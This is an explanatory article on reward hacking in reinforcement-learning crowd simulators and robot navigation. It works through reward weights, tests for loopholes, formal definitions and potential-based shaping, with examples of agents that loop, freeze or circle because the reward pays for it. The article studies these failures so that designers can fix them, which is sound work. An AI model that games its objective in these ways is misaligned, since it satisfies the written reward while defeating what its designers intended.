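# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning crowd simulators with hand-designed rewards

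## What is a reinforcement-learning crowd simulator, and what does its reward contain?

A crowd simulator is a program that moves many virtual pedestrians through a shared space. Film and game studios use simulators to fill scenes with background characters. Planners use them to lay out stations and shopping malls, or to test how an airport or a stadium would empty in an emergency. In most simulators, a programmer writes the rule by which each pedestrian walks. In some newer ones, the pedestrians learn this rule through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score called the reward. The designer writes only the reward, which might go up when a pedestrian gets nearer to its destination and down when it bumps into someone.

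Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well on the written reward without achieving what the designer wanted. *Crowd Simulation by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Won and Lee, 2018) reports that, under its reward, a pedestrian could sometimes score higher by spinning around its target without ever touching it than by walking straight there.

### Walking rules written by hand

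The best-known hand-written rule is the social force model. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) treats a walker as if forces acted on it. One force pulls the walker back towards its desired speed and direction within about half a second, and others push it away from people and walls, more strongly the closer they are. With little more than these forces, simulated walkers heading the same way formed lanes, as real ones do. Reciprocal collision avoidance works on velocities instead of forces. In the version described in *Least-effort trajectories lead to emergent crowd behaviors* (Guy, Curtis and colleagues, 2012), an agent calculates for each neighbour the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep the two apart for a set number of seconds. It makes half of that change, assuming the neighbour will make the other half. From the velocities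 still open to it, the agent chooses the one expected to get it to its goal with the least bodily energy.

In both methods, a programmer who sees a pedestrian do something odd can trace it to a line in the rule. This isn't possible in a reinforcement-learning simulator, because the walking rule is learned through training.

### How the agents learn

An agent is one simulated pedestrian that chooses its own movement at each time step, which usually lasts about a tenth of a second. (In the robotics work discussed below, the agent is a robot.) At the start of each step, the agent receives an observation of its goal's location, its own speed and its surroundings. Some designers represent the surroundings as a fan of rays that measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction, while others supply the positions and velocities of the nearest neighbours directly. The agent then chooses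 an action, such as a new speed and heading. The simulator moves everyone and gives each agent a number, which is its reward for that step.

The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In current simulators it is a neural network, and researchers call the method deep reinforcement learning when that network has several layers. At first the policy moves agents roughly at random. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely and actions that led to less reward less likely. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, keeps each adjustment small so that one unusually good or bad batch cannot undo what the agents have already learned. During training, the simulator picks each action at random from a range around the policy's preferred one, because agents need this randomness to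 discover better actions.

Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt from start to finish. The sum is usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number a little below one. With γ = 0.99, a common value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a reward 200 steps away for about 13%. Lee and colleagues used 0.95, so a reward five seconds away counted for less than 8%. Discounting keeps the sum from growing without end and makes training steadier. It also gives an agent a reason to collect rewards early and put off penalties.

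Designers set a time limit for each episode, a number of steps after which it ends even if some agents have not arrived. Without this limit, an agent stuck behind a pillar would hold up training indefinitely.

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) gave all agents the same policy network, but each agent acted on its own observation and received only its own reward. An agent in such a crowd gets no direct reward for letting another through, so it learns to make room only as far as this improves its own return. As its policy changes during training, its neighbours' behaviour changes too, because they all follow the same policy.

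Lee and colleagues built one of the first reinforcement-learning crowd simulators to use deep networks. Each agent sensed its surroundings through 20 rays spread over 180 degrees and remembered a few earlier readings so that it could detect movement. Training began with one agent and a target, then added a few obstacles or other agents, and finally used the full scene. The scenes included two groups meeting in a hallway, two groups crossing at right angles, and 8 to 24 agents on a circle who all had to reach the opposite side. A single policy handled all of them, and its crowds looked comparable to those of two hand-written methods that needed tuning for each scene. Lee and colleagues' main claim was that a simple reward had been enough to train this policy.

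### The five common reward terms

A reward in this field is nearly always a sum of terms, each with a weight that the designer sets. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) collected five such terms from earlier crowd work. In the formulas below, c_g, c_p, c_v, c_c and c_t are the weights.

1. Reaching the goal: + c_g, once, on arrival.
2. Approaching the goal: + c_p × (distance to the goal one step ago − distance now), at every step.
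3. Keeping a comfortable speed: − c_v × |v − v*|^c_e, at every step, where v is the agent's speed, v* the comfortable speed, and c_e an exponent that sets how steeply the charge grows.
4. Colliding: − c_c for every collision, at every step while it lasts.
5. Taking time: − c_t at every step.

(The 2022 paper prints the two distances in the second term the other way round, which would charge agents for making progress. Its worked calculations pay for each metre gained, as Lee and colleagues did, so the printed sign must be a slip.)

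Only the first term defines the agent's task, but an agent trained on it alone learns slowly. An untrained agent wandering at random across a 20-metre square will seldom touch its goal, so nearly all its early attempts earn no reward. The approach term adds a small reward for every step towards the goal and subtracts it for every step away, so the agent gets useful feedback from the start. Adding reward that guides learning without being part of the aim is called reward shaping, and a term that rewards each metre gained is called a guiding potential.

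The speed term counteracts discounting and the time penalty, which both push agents to hurry. Without it, an agent that can move at 2 m/s will do so, even though people out for a walk move more slowly. Many designers avoid the problem by making the comfortable speed the maximum speed, as Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*. But then no agent can speed up to get past someone. A speed term lets agents walk faster when they have reason to, with a penalty. Lee and colleagues used a looser version that penalized only turning faster than 45 degrees a second and speeds outside a band from −0.5 to 1.5 m/s, so agents could stand still without a penalty from this term.

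The collision term is easy to justify because agents that walk into or through each other ruin the scene. The time term is a small constant penalty at each time step that encourages agents to finish sooner. Designers carried it over from other goal-reaching tasks in reinforcement learning.

### Where the weights come from

Each term is easy to justify, but their relative weights are harder to justify. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) ask whether it is acceptable to arrive two seconds earlier if that means a 5% higher risk of bumping into someone. A person about to miss a train would answer differently from the same person strolling in a park. The reward still needs a single set of coefficients, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues call "largely arbitrary". They took starting values from earlier papers and adjusted them by hand until the behaviour looked reasonable. The resulting values were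 10 for arriving, 1 per metre of progress, 0.75 for the speed term with an exponent of 1, and 0.005 per step for time. In their main training runs, the collision penalty was 0.05 per step.

With these weights, an agent that walks 8 metres to its goal at 1.33 m/s earns 10 for arriving and 8 for progress, and loses about 0.4 for time, before discounting. An agent that stands still misses the comfortable speed by 1.33 m/s, so it loses 0.75 × 1.33, or about 1, at every step. By the formulas as written, stopping for a single step to let someone pass carries the same penalty as pushing against them for twenty steps. Probably no one would choose that trade-off if asked directly.

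The reward is still usually a hand-built sum, at least in robot navigation, where recent surveys are available and the terms are much the same as in crowd simulation. *Sensing, Social, and Motion Intelligence in Embodied Navigation* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical navigation reward as a weighted sum of success, progress, safety and effort. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 works on robots that move among people. All of these works used a collision penalty, an arrival reward and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to a person, and many added rewards for progress or penalties for time taken.

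The rewards in three 2026 papers follow the same pattern. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a virtual pedestrian to cross a road in front of cars. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) train robots to move through crowds. The table lists their main reward terms alongside those of the two crowd simulators.

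| Reward | Arriving | Progress | Collision | Time, per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | none | 4 per metre | −3 per step | none |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) | 10 | 1 per metre | −0.05 per step | −0.005 |
| *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* | 40 | 5 for the whole crossing | −120, and the episode ends | −0.02 |
| *H2INT* (robot) | 10 | 4 per metre | −20 | −0.025 |
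| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* (robot) | 1 | weight of 0.03 | −0.5 for a person, −0.05 for an obstacle | none |

Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ratios between weights matter more than their absolute sizes. These ratios vary widely between models. One collision cancels the reward for three arrivals in the model of a pedestrian among cars, two in the first robot model and half of one in the second. Some of this variation is justified, since being hit by a car is worse than being brushed by a shoulder. But the two robots face the same kind of situation, and their penalties for hitting a person, relative to the reward for arriving, still differ by a factor of four. In the pedestrian model, one collision also carries the same penalty as 6,000 time steps, or ten minutes of waiting at the kerb. *OpenSocInt* (2026), a training environment for robots among people,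 leaves the weights for each user to set.

### Energy and the comfortable speed

Because every designer's reward is different, total reward cannot tell anyone which of two crowds walks better. Both crowd studies by Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore also measure energy, using a formula from research on human walking. A person who moves at speed v uses about

2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second

for each kilogram of body mass. The first number is the cost of merely being alive and upright, and the second grows with speed. As Guy and colleagues explain, the curve comes from measurements of how much oxygen people consumed while walking on a treadmill at various speeds, and these values describe an average adult man.

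The comfortable speed follows from the formula. A walker who has to cover a fixed distance cares about energy per metre, and since one metre takes 1/v seconds, that is

(2.23 + 1.26v²) / v = 2.23/v + 1.26v.

A slow walker spends a long time paying the first part, while a fast one pays heavily for the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where 2.23/v² = 1.26. Hence

v* = √(2.23/1.26) ≈ 1.33 m/s.

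At that speed, walking a metre takes about 3.35 joules per kilogram. Walking at 2 m/s takes only about 8% more energy per metre, and walking at 0.8 m/s about 13% more. Guy and colleagues note that the predicted speed of 1.33 m/s matches the average measured when people have plenty of room. Helbing and Molnár had already given their simulated walkers a mean desired speed of 1.34 m/s, based on separate data.

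The calculation is per metre and assumes that the person will cover the distance anyway. Per second, an agent that stands still uses 2.23 joules per kilogram, exactly half of what it uses at its comfortable speed. The formula also ignores speeding up, slowing down and turning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) added a correction for changes in speed. They use energy as a proxy for human-likeness but acknowledge that it leaves out long-term goals and subtler interactions between people.

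### The two crowd studies

Most of the controlled evidence on these rewards comes from the 2022 and 2023 studies. The same four researchers wrote both, so the second is not an independent check on the first. In each study, they trained agents in a handful of standard scenes.

| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) | Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle: everyone crosses to the opposite point | 12 or 30 agents | 40 agents, obstacles in the middle |
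| Corridor: two groups meet head-on | 50 agents | 50 agents |
| Crossing: two streams meet at right angles | 50 agents | 50 agents |
| Random starts and goals, with obstacles | 20 agents | not used |
| Choke point: one group passes a narrow gap | not used | 20 agents |
| Moving car: a large obstacle blocks the way, then clears it | not used | 20 agents |
| Time step | 1/12 second | 1/10 second |
| Time limit | 200 steps in the one-agent calculations | 200 steps (20 seconds) |
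| Training runs | 1,800 in a preliminary search, then 8 per setting | 8 per reward and scene |

In the 2022 study, the agents are discs with a radius of 0.2 metres and a top speed of 2 m/s. They move in a 20-by-20-metre area under a physics engine, so agents that collide get in each other's way. The study's 1,800 runs all used one fixed reward and compared ways of observing and moving, so they provide little evidence about rewards. Its findings about rewards are based on a calculation with a single agent walking in a straight line and on smaller experiments that varied the exponent of the speed term and the size of the collision penalty. Each policy was trained in only one scene, and every agent had a single destination, so the results give little evidence of how the same rewards would perform in a building with many rooms.

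The 2023 study examines the reward itself, training agents on ten rewards in all five scenes and on several more variants in the circle. All ten reward arrival and penalise collisions. They differ mainly in how they treat speed, energy and progress, and some switch from one set of terms to another partway through training. Each agent draws its own values for the two parameters in the energy formula, so comfortable speeds vary across the crowd, and an agent disappears from the scene once it touches its goal. The study compares results using a score called Energy+, which is energy use, corrected for acceleration, plus a penalty for agents that never arrive.

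## When does strange crowd behaviour count as reward hacking?

A trained pedestrian may circle, freeze or shake for any of three reasons. The odd movement may earn more reward than sensible walking would. Training may have settled on a mediocre policy when a better one would have earned more. Or the policy may be sound and the odd movement may come from the simulator, which picks actions partly at random and may handle contact between bodies badly.

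Strange crowd movement counts as reward hacking when it earns more reward than the intended movement would. Designers need to distinguish this from incomplete training because the remedies conflict. More training helps a policy that hasn't finished learning, but it only reinforces odd behaviour that the reward favours. And a designer who rewrites a sound reward because one training run failed may make it worse.

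### Repairing the path and comparing returns

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple test for reward functions in self-driving cars. The designer takes the path the agent followed, changes it just enough to remove the undesirable behaviour, and calculates the return of both paths under the written reward. If the odd path earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The test needs only a reward formula and two paths, so it works for pedestrians too.

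This invented example uses the weights from the 2022 crowd study: rewards of 10 for arriving and 1 per metre of progress, and penalties of 0.005 per step for time and 0.75 per step for each metre per second by which the agent's speed differs from 1.33 m/s. An agent has to walk 8 metres, and halfway there a group blocks a gap for two seconds, or 24 steps. The agent walks a small loop at 1.33 m/s instead of waiting, gets back to the same spot as the gap clears, and carries on. The smallest repair is to replace the loop with two seconds of standing still. Both versions take 96 steps and make 8 metres of progress, because the loop ends where it began.

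- Looping: 10 + 8 − 96 × 0.005 ≈ 17.5
- Waiting: 10 + 8 − 96 × 0.005 − 24 × 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ −6.4

The loop earns about 24 more than waiting, so the reward is at fault.

Suppose another agent stops at the same gap and never moves again, even after the group has left. When the episode ends at step 200, it has earned 4 for progress, lost 1 for time and lost about 164 for standing still. Waiting two seconds and then walking on would have earned far more. This reward does not explain the freezing, so the designer should look at the training.

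| Path | Return, undiscounted | Return with γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loops for two seconds, then walks on | 18 | 9 |
| Waits for two seconds, then walks on | −6 | −6 |
| Stops at the gap for good | −161 | −53 |

Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting because they see discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm, not part of the task. But training maximises the discounted return, so anyone explaining learned behaviour should calculate both. If the odd path has the higher return only with discounting, the discount factor is partly responsible for the behaviour. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) describe such a case, in which an agent rewarded only for saving energy does best by never setting off.

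Whether the behaviour counts as reward hacking also depends on the reward weights. Suppose the designer raises the collision penalty from 0.05 to 20 per step, and getting through the gap would mean brushing against someone for eight steps, or two thirds of a second. The penalties would then total 160, and the frozen agent would get a higher total reward than one that went through. With discounting, five steps of contact are enough to make freezing score higher. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) tried a penalty of 20 in a crossing with 50 agents, and most of them stayed where they were.

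The test has limits. In a crowd, the neighbours would have reacted to the repaired path, so the designer has to rerun the scene from the moment of the repair and let everyone else follow the learned policy. The result also covers only two paths. As Knox and colleagues note, finding a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order reveals a flaw in the reward but not how serious it is. Some loopholes only limit performance. Their example is a car in a racing game that stayed in the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, and never found the fastest line.

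### Training that stops short

The 2023 crowd study includes a useful comparison, though it was made for a different purpose. In the corridor scene, agents trained from the start on a reward combining energy use and progress ended with an Energy+ score of 96.2 (lower is better). Other agents began with a simpler reward, for progress and against walking too fast, then switched to the same energy reward and ended at 63.3. Both groups had the same final reward, so it cannot explain the gap. The first group could have walked more efficiently but did not learn to.

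In the moving-car scene, starting with the simpler reward did harm. Agents that began with it learned to rush past in front of the car and had trouble unlearning this after the switch to the energy reward. Agents that trained on the energy reward from the start waited for the car or walked behind it. The scores were 95.6 and 85.1, each with a margin of 8 to 9 points, so the difference in behaviour is better evidence than the difference in scores. Rushing was a reasonable response to the simpler reward and became a training failure when the reward changed.

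Recent theory suggests why training can stall like this even with a perfect reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimisation. In the simplest version of their model, each update strengthens an option in proportion to how often the policy picks it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. An option picked 30% of the time that beats the average by 1 gets a push of 0.3, while a much better option that beats the average by 10 but is picked only 1% of the time gets a push of 0.1. The policy therefore shifts more towards the mediocre option, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. Their model has a single situation and no neural network, and they had language models in mind, so it illustrates the problem in crowds without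 proving that it occurs there. In a crowd simulator, standing still can be such a mediocre option when the reward penalises effort.

A designer who suspects a training failure can retrain from different random starting points, or from a policy that already walks sensibly. If any run reaches a clearly higher return, the original policy was stuck at a lower one.

### Shaking, sampling and the physics engine

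Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) list "instability" among the common failures of trained crowds. During training, their simulator draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on the policy's preferred action. The designer must then decide whether to keep this randomness after training. If it stays, agents make small erratic movements and occasional mistakes. If the simulator always uses the preferred action, the jitter disappears, but an agent can get stuck against an obstacle or another agent. Training never optimised this steadier version of the policy, and the randomness presumably used to nudge agents free.

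Movement driven by random draws looks jerky because each draw is independent of the last. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, trained simulated robot arms and a robot hand with noise that instead drifts gradually from step to step. This cut jerkiness during training by about two thirds. The finished policies, tested without noise, succeeded about as often as before, so removing the jerkiness caused by sampling had not harmed what the robots learned. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that researchers had paid little attention to this jerkiness because it is less noticeable in simulation than on a real robot, where it wears out motors.

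Replaying the scene with every action set to the centre of the policy's action distribution shows whether sampling caused the shaking. If the shaking continues, the policy network is one possible cause. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) reports shaky behaviour in policies with no randomness, and *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) attributes it to networks that react too strongly to tiny changes in their input. Agents in a crowd are likely to be exposed to this because their neighbours' positions change at every step.

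Strange behaviour may also come from the reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show that when a reward doesn't penalise the action itself, the best policy often switches between extremes, such as full acceleration and full braking. In the systems they analyse, an action's value changes linearly with its strength, so the best choice is at one extreme. A penalty that grows with the square of the action makes this relationship curved, so the best choice can lie in between. Consistent with this, *Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that removing the smoothness penalties from a humanoid robot's reward increased rapid jitter in 4,309 of 4,319 movement clips.

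Often the reward for strange behaviour is close to the reward for normal behaviour. Take the 8-metre walk again, without the blocked gap, and suppose that the agent veers 20 degrees left and right on alternate steps. It arrives about five steps late. Under the 2022 weights, walking straight earns 0.02 more out of 17.6, or about 0.35 more out of 10.3 with discounting. The zigzag is not reward hacking, because the repaired, straight path scores higher, but the difference gives training very little signal to remove it. A designer who wants it gone has to add a reward term for it.

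The physics engine can distort movement as well. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 2022 study, the engine updated the agents' positions ten times for every decision, repeating the same action each time. They acknowledged that the handling of collisions could affect the results, but they expected the effect to be small and did not test it. Twitching that occurs only when agents touch, and that changes with the engine's settings, probably comes from the engine. The engine and the reward can also jointly cause strange behaviour. If an engine throws two overlapping agents apart, one may land a metre closer to its goal and receive a progress reward for the collision.

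### Why almost every reward is hackable in theory

The repaired-path test compares two paths. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers all policies at once. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is what the designer wrote down. The two are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

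A's expected return is higher than B's under the proxy, but lower than B's under the true reward.

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and improving a policy's proxy return can never reduce its true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, because omitting the kitchen never reverses a ranking. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random, because it can then rank two policies in the wrong order. Always cleaning the attic alone has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

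The same thing happens in general because expected return is linear in visit counts. A visit count is the number of times a policy is expected to take a given action in a given situation, with later visits discounted. Expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that situation and action. So if an agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, its expected return is halfway between theirs.

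Each reward can be rescaled so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. If the two rewards have different best or worst policies, the pair is already hackable. Otherwise, some other policy might score 0.8 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. By linearity, a mixture that follows the best policy 65% of the time and the worst policy otherwise scores 0.65 on both. The mixture beats the other policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The same construction works for any policy whose two scores differ.

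Only two kinds of unhackable pair remain. Either the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both. An agent that mixes policies this way has to remember the coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that respond only to the current situation. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. With a finite list of policies, as with the cleaning robot that never acts at random, unhackable pairs beyond these two kinds always exist.

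These proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions and a single decision-maker, so they do not strictly apply to crowds. But a crowd policy that draws speeds and headings from a bell curve can mix behaviours in endlessly many ways. To be unhackable, a hand-written crowd reward would have to rank every possible policy exactly as its designer would, and surely none does. Practically every crowd reward is therefore hackable by this definition, including those that produce good crowds. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

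### Comparing the trained crowd with a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that can tell a good outcome from a bad one. It uses a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward. It has two conditions:

1. Under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the situations and actions that occur.
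2. A policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, and the comparison with the base policy excludes results that are merely mediocre.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short journey times, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy is a standard model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

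The account fits the looping pedestrian well. People who walk at 1.33 m/s are nearly always going somewhere, so rewarding that speed looks sensible. During training, however, the agent learned to walk in loops at that speed without going anywhere.

For a crowd, the base policy could come from recordings of real pedestrians or from a rule-based simulator such as the social force model. Using recordings causes two problems. They show only what people did in the situations they met, so the designer would first need a model that imitates those people in new situations. And if the true reward is simply resemblance to real people, everyone recorded gets the maximum, so the true reward never varies and its correlation with the proxy cannot be calculated. Any trained crowd that is even slightly less realistic then counts as worse than the base policy.

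A rule-based simulator, such as the social force model, is a lower and more practical standard. If the trained crowd is worse than one simulated with the social force model, the designer would have done better to keep that model.

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the term whenever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some situation and action, which would include loopholes no agent has found. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the base-policy definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an outcome detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent at all. That baseline makes sense for a robot in a busy station,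 but for an animated crowd it would be an empty street.

### Nobody has written down the true reward

All these definitions assume that a true reward exists, even if the designer cannot state it in full. In the traffic example, it was easy to state as the sum of the journey times. There is no such formula for moving like a human. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) call crowd simulation "underdefined", and by their 2023 paper they had found no established measure of human-likeness. The true reward also depends on the purpose. A slight tremor in every pedestrian would ruin a film shot, but it might make no difference to an engineer who wants to know how quickly a stadium empties.

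This is a good reason to rely on the repaired-path test, which only requires people to judge which of two paths looks more natural, not to score human-likeness. Most people would agree that waiting at a blocked gap is more natural than walking in a circle. They might disagree about subtler cases, such as how much space to give a stranger, and the test can't settle whether the reward is wrong in those cases.

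Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) call a mismatch between the reward and the designer's aim a "value alignment failure" and list it among the common failures of trained crowds. They attribute it to the arbitrary reward weights. They also describe crowds in which one group walks efficiently to its destination while the other stands still for the whole episode, so the success rate stays at 50%. They treat this as another form of the same problem but do not compare the returns. Under the weights in the worked example, a group that waited its turn and then walked would earn much more than one that never moved, so stalled training is at least as likely an explanation as a mismatched reward.

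Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it unfairly implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward, and they prefer to speak of loopholes. Their objection is reasonable, since the looping pedestrian did exactly what it was rewarded for and the mistake was the designer's. The established term is still useful for finding the relevant research, as long as it doesn't lead the designer to try to fix the agent instead of the reward.

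## Why do agents circle, take detours or shake instead of slowing down?

Circling, detours and shaking have different causes in the reward function. An agent may circle because it earns reward for approaching its goal and gets no penalty for moving away. It may take a detour because a speed term penalises slowing down but not walking further than necessary. And it may shake because no term penalises abrupt movement.

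### Rewarding progress without penalising retreat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

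*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating this eventually earns more than any reward for reaching the goal.

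A crowd simulator would make the same mistake if it used the 2022 weights (10 for arriving, 1 per metre of progress, 0.005 per step for time) without the deduction for moving away. An agent 8 metres from its goal would earn about 17.6, undiscounted, by walking straight there at 1.33 m/s. It would earn about 24 by pacing back and forth for 128 steps first and then walking, arriving just before the 200-step time limit. Discounting reduces the value of a delayed arrival, but it doesn't remove the reward for pacing. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent just short of its goal could earn about 5 by pacing there forever, so it would still do better to arrive if the arrival reward were 10, but not if it were 4.

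Knox and colleagues list this kind of circling as a common loophole. The crowd rewards described so far do not have this loophole, because they subtract as much for each metre lost as they add for each metre gained.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s. The potential should be higher in situations that are closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

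F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it can't change where it started. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term is zero by the end of the episode. Every policy then gets the same total from the extra reward, and moving in a loop can't increase it.

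In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so a step forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything. Because the shift is the same for every policy, shaping also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to use such a reward without changing the best policy.

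The theorem concerns a single learner, but in a crowd the other agents' policies also change during training. If those policies are held fixed, each agent faces a one-agent problem, so shaping doesn't change which policies are its best responses to the others. Shaping can still change which of several stable patterns the crowd settles into, such as passing on the left or on the right.

A good potential estimates how much return the agent can still earn from each situation. In an open space, the negative straight-line distance to the goal is a reasonable estimate. It is a poor one behind a long wall, where an agent has to walk away from its goal to reach the door. The theorem still guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the early feedback discourages the agent from walking to the door. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) suggest using the length of the shortest walkable path instead,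 taking obstacles and other agents into account.

Potentials can also handle waypoints, which a crowd simulator would need in a building with many rooms. Klassen describes a test from the original paper in which an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag collected, so returning to an old flag earned nothing. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, gives a robot moving through dense crowds a reward of 10 for being within 0.2 metres of a waypoint and 20 for reaching the goal. As printed, the formula would give the 10 at every step the robot is that close, so it could earn more by staying at a waypoint for three steps than by reaching the goal. Presumably the program gave the reward only once per waypoint.

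Few designers check for this. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that 13 clearly contained shaping rewards. They examined eight of these in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the real objective or discussed whether it was safe.

### The discount factor and the plain distance difference

Crowd simulators usually reward the plain difference in distance to the goal, without the γ from the theorem. Suppose an agent steps 0.1 metres towards its goal and then 0.1 metres back, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per metre. The step forward earns 0.1, and the step back brings a penalty of 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099 because it comes one step later. The agent ends where it began with a total discounted reward of 0.001, whereas standing still would have earned it nothing.

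The table compares this with the theorem's version, using minus the distance as the potential.

| Two steps, starting 8 m from the goal | Plain difference | With γ, as in the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 m forward, then back | 0.001 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 m back, then forward | −0.001 | 0.159 |

The theorem's version rewards an agent for standing still, but it gives the same amount for anything the agent does in between, so the agent has no reason to stand still.

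The extra reward from the plain difference is too small to explain much visible circling. Repeating the forward-and-back step forever gives a return of about 0.05, half as much as taking one 0.1-metre step forward and staying there. An agent waiting in front of a blocked gap can't begin with a step forward, and beginning with a step back lowers its return.

The missing γ matters more for speed. If d is the distance before a step and d′ the distance after it, then

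d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′.

The first bracket is the theorem's safe reward. The rest is a penalty at every step, equal to 1% of the remaining distance when γ = 0.99, so rewarding the plain distance difference also gives agents a reason to hurry. At 8 metres from the goal, the penalty is 0.08 per step, 16 times the explicit time penalty in the 2022 weights.

This may not be a mistake. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) point out that the theorem preserves the best policy for the discounted return, but a crowd designer wants low energy use over the whole walk, with later effort counting as much as earlier effort. They take the theorem as inspiration and use a plain difference in distance, scaled to the energy used in walking.

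### Detours at the comfortable speed

The speed term, which penalises deviation from the comfortable speed v*, stops agents from hurrying only if its weight is large enough. In a single-agent calculation, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) found that, with an exponent of 1, the weight had to be at least about 0.09. Below that, the agent did best at its top speed of 2 m/s. They used a weight of 0.75, well above the threshold.

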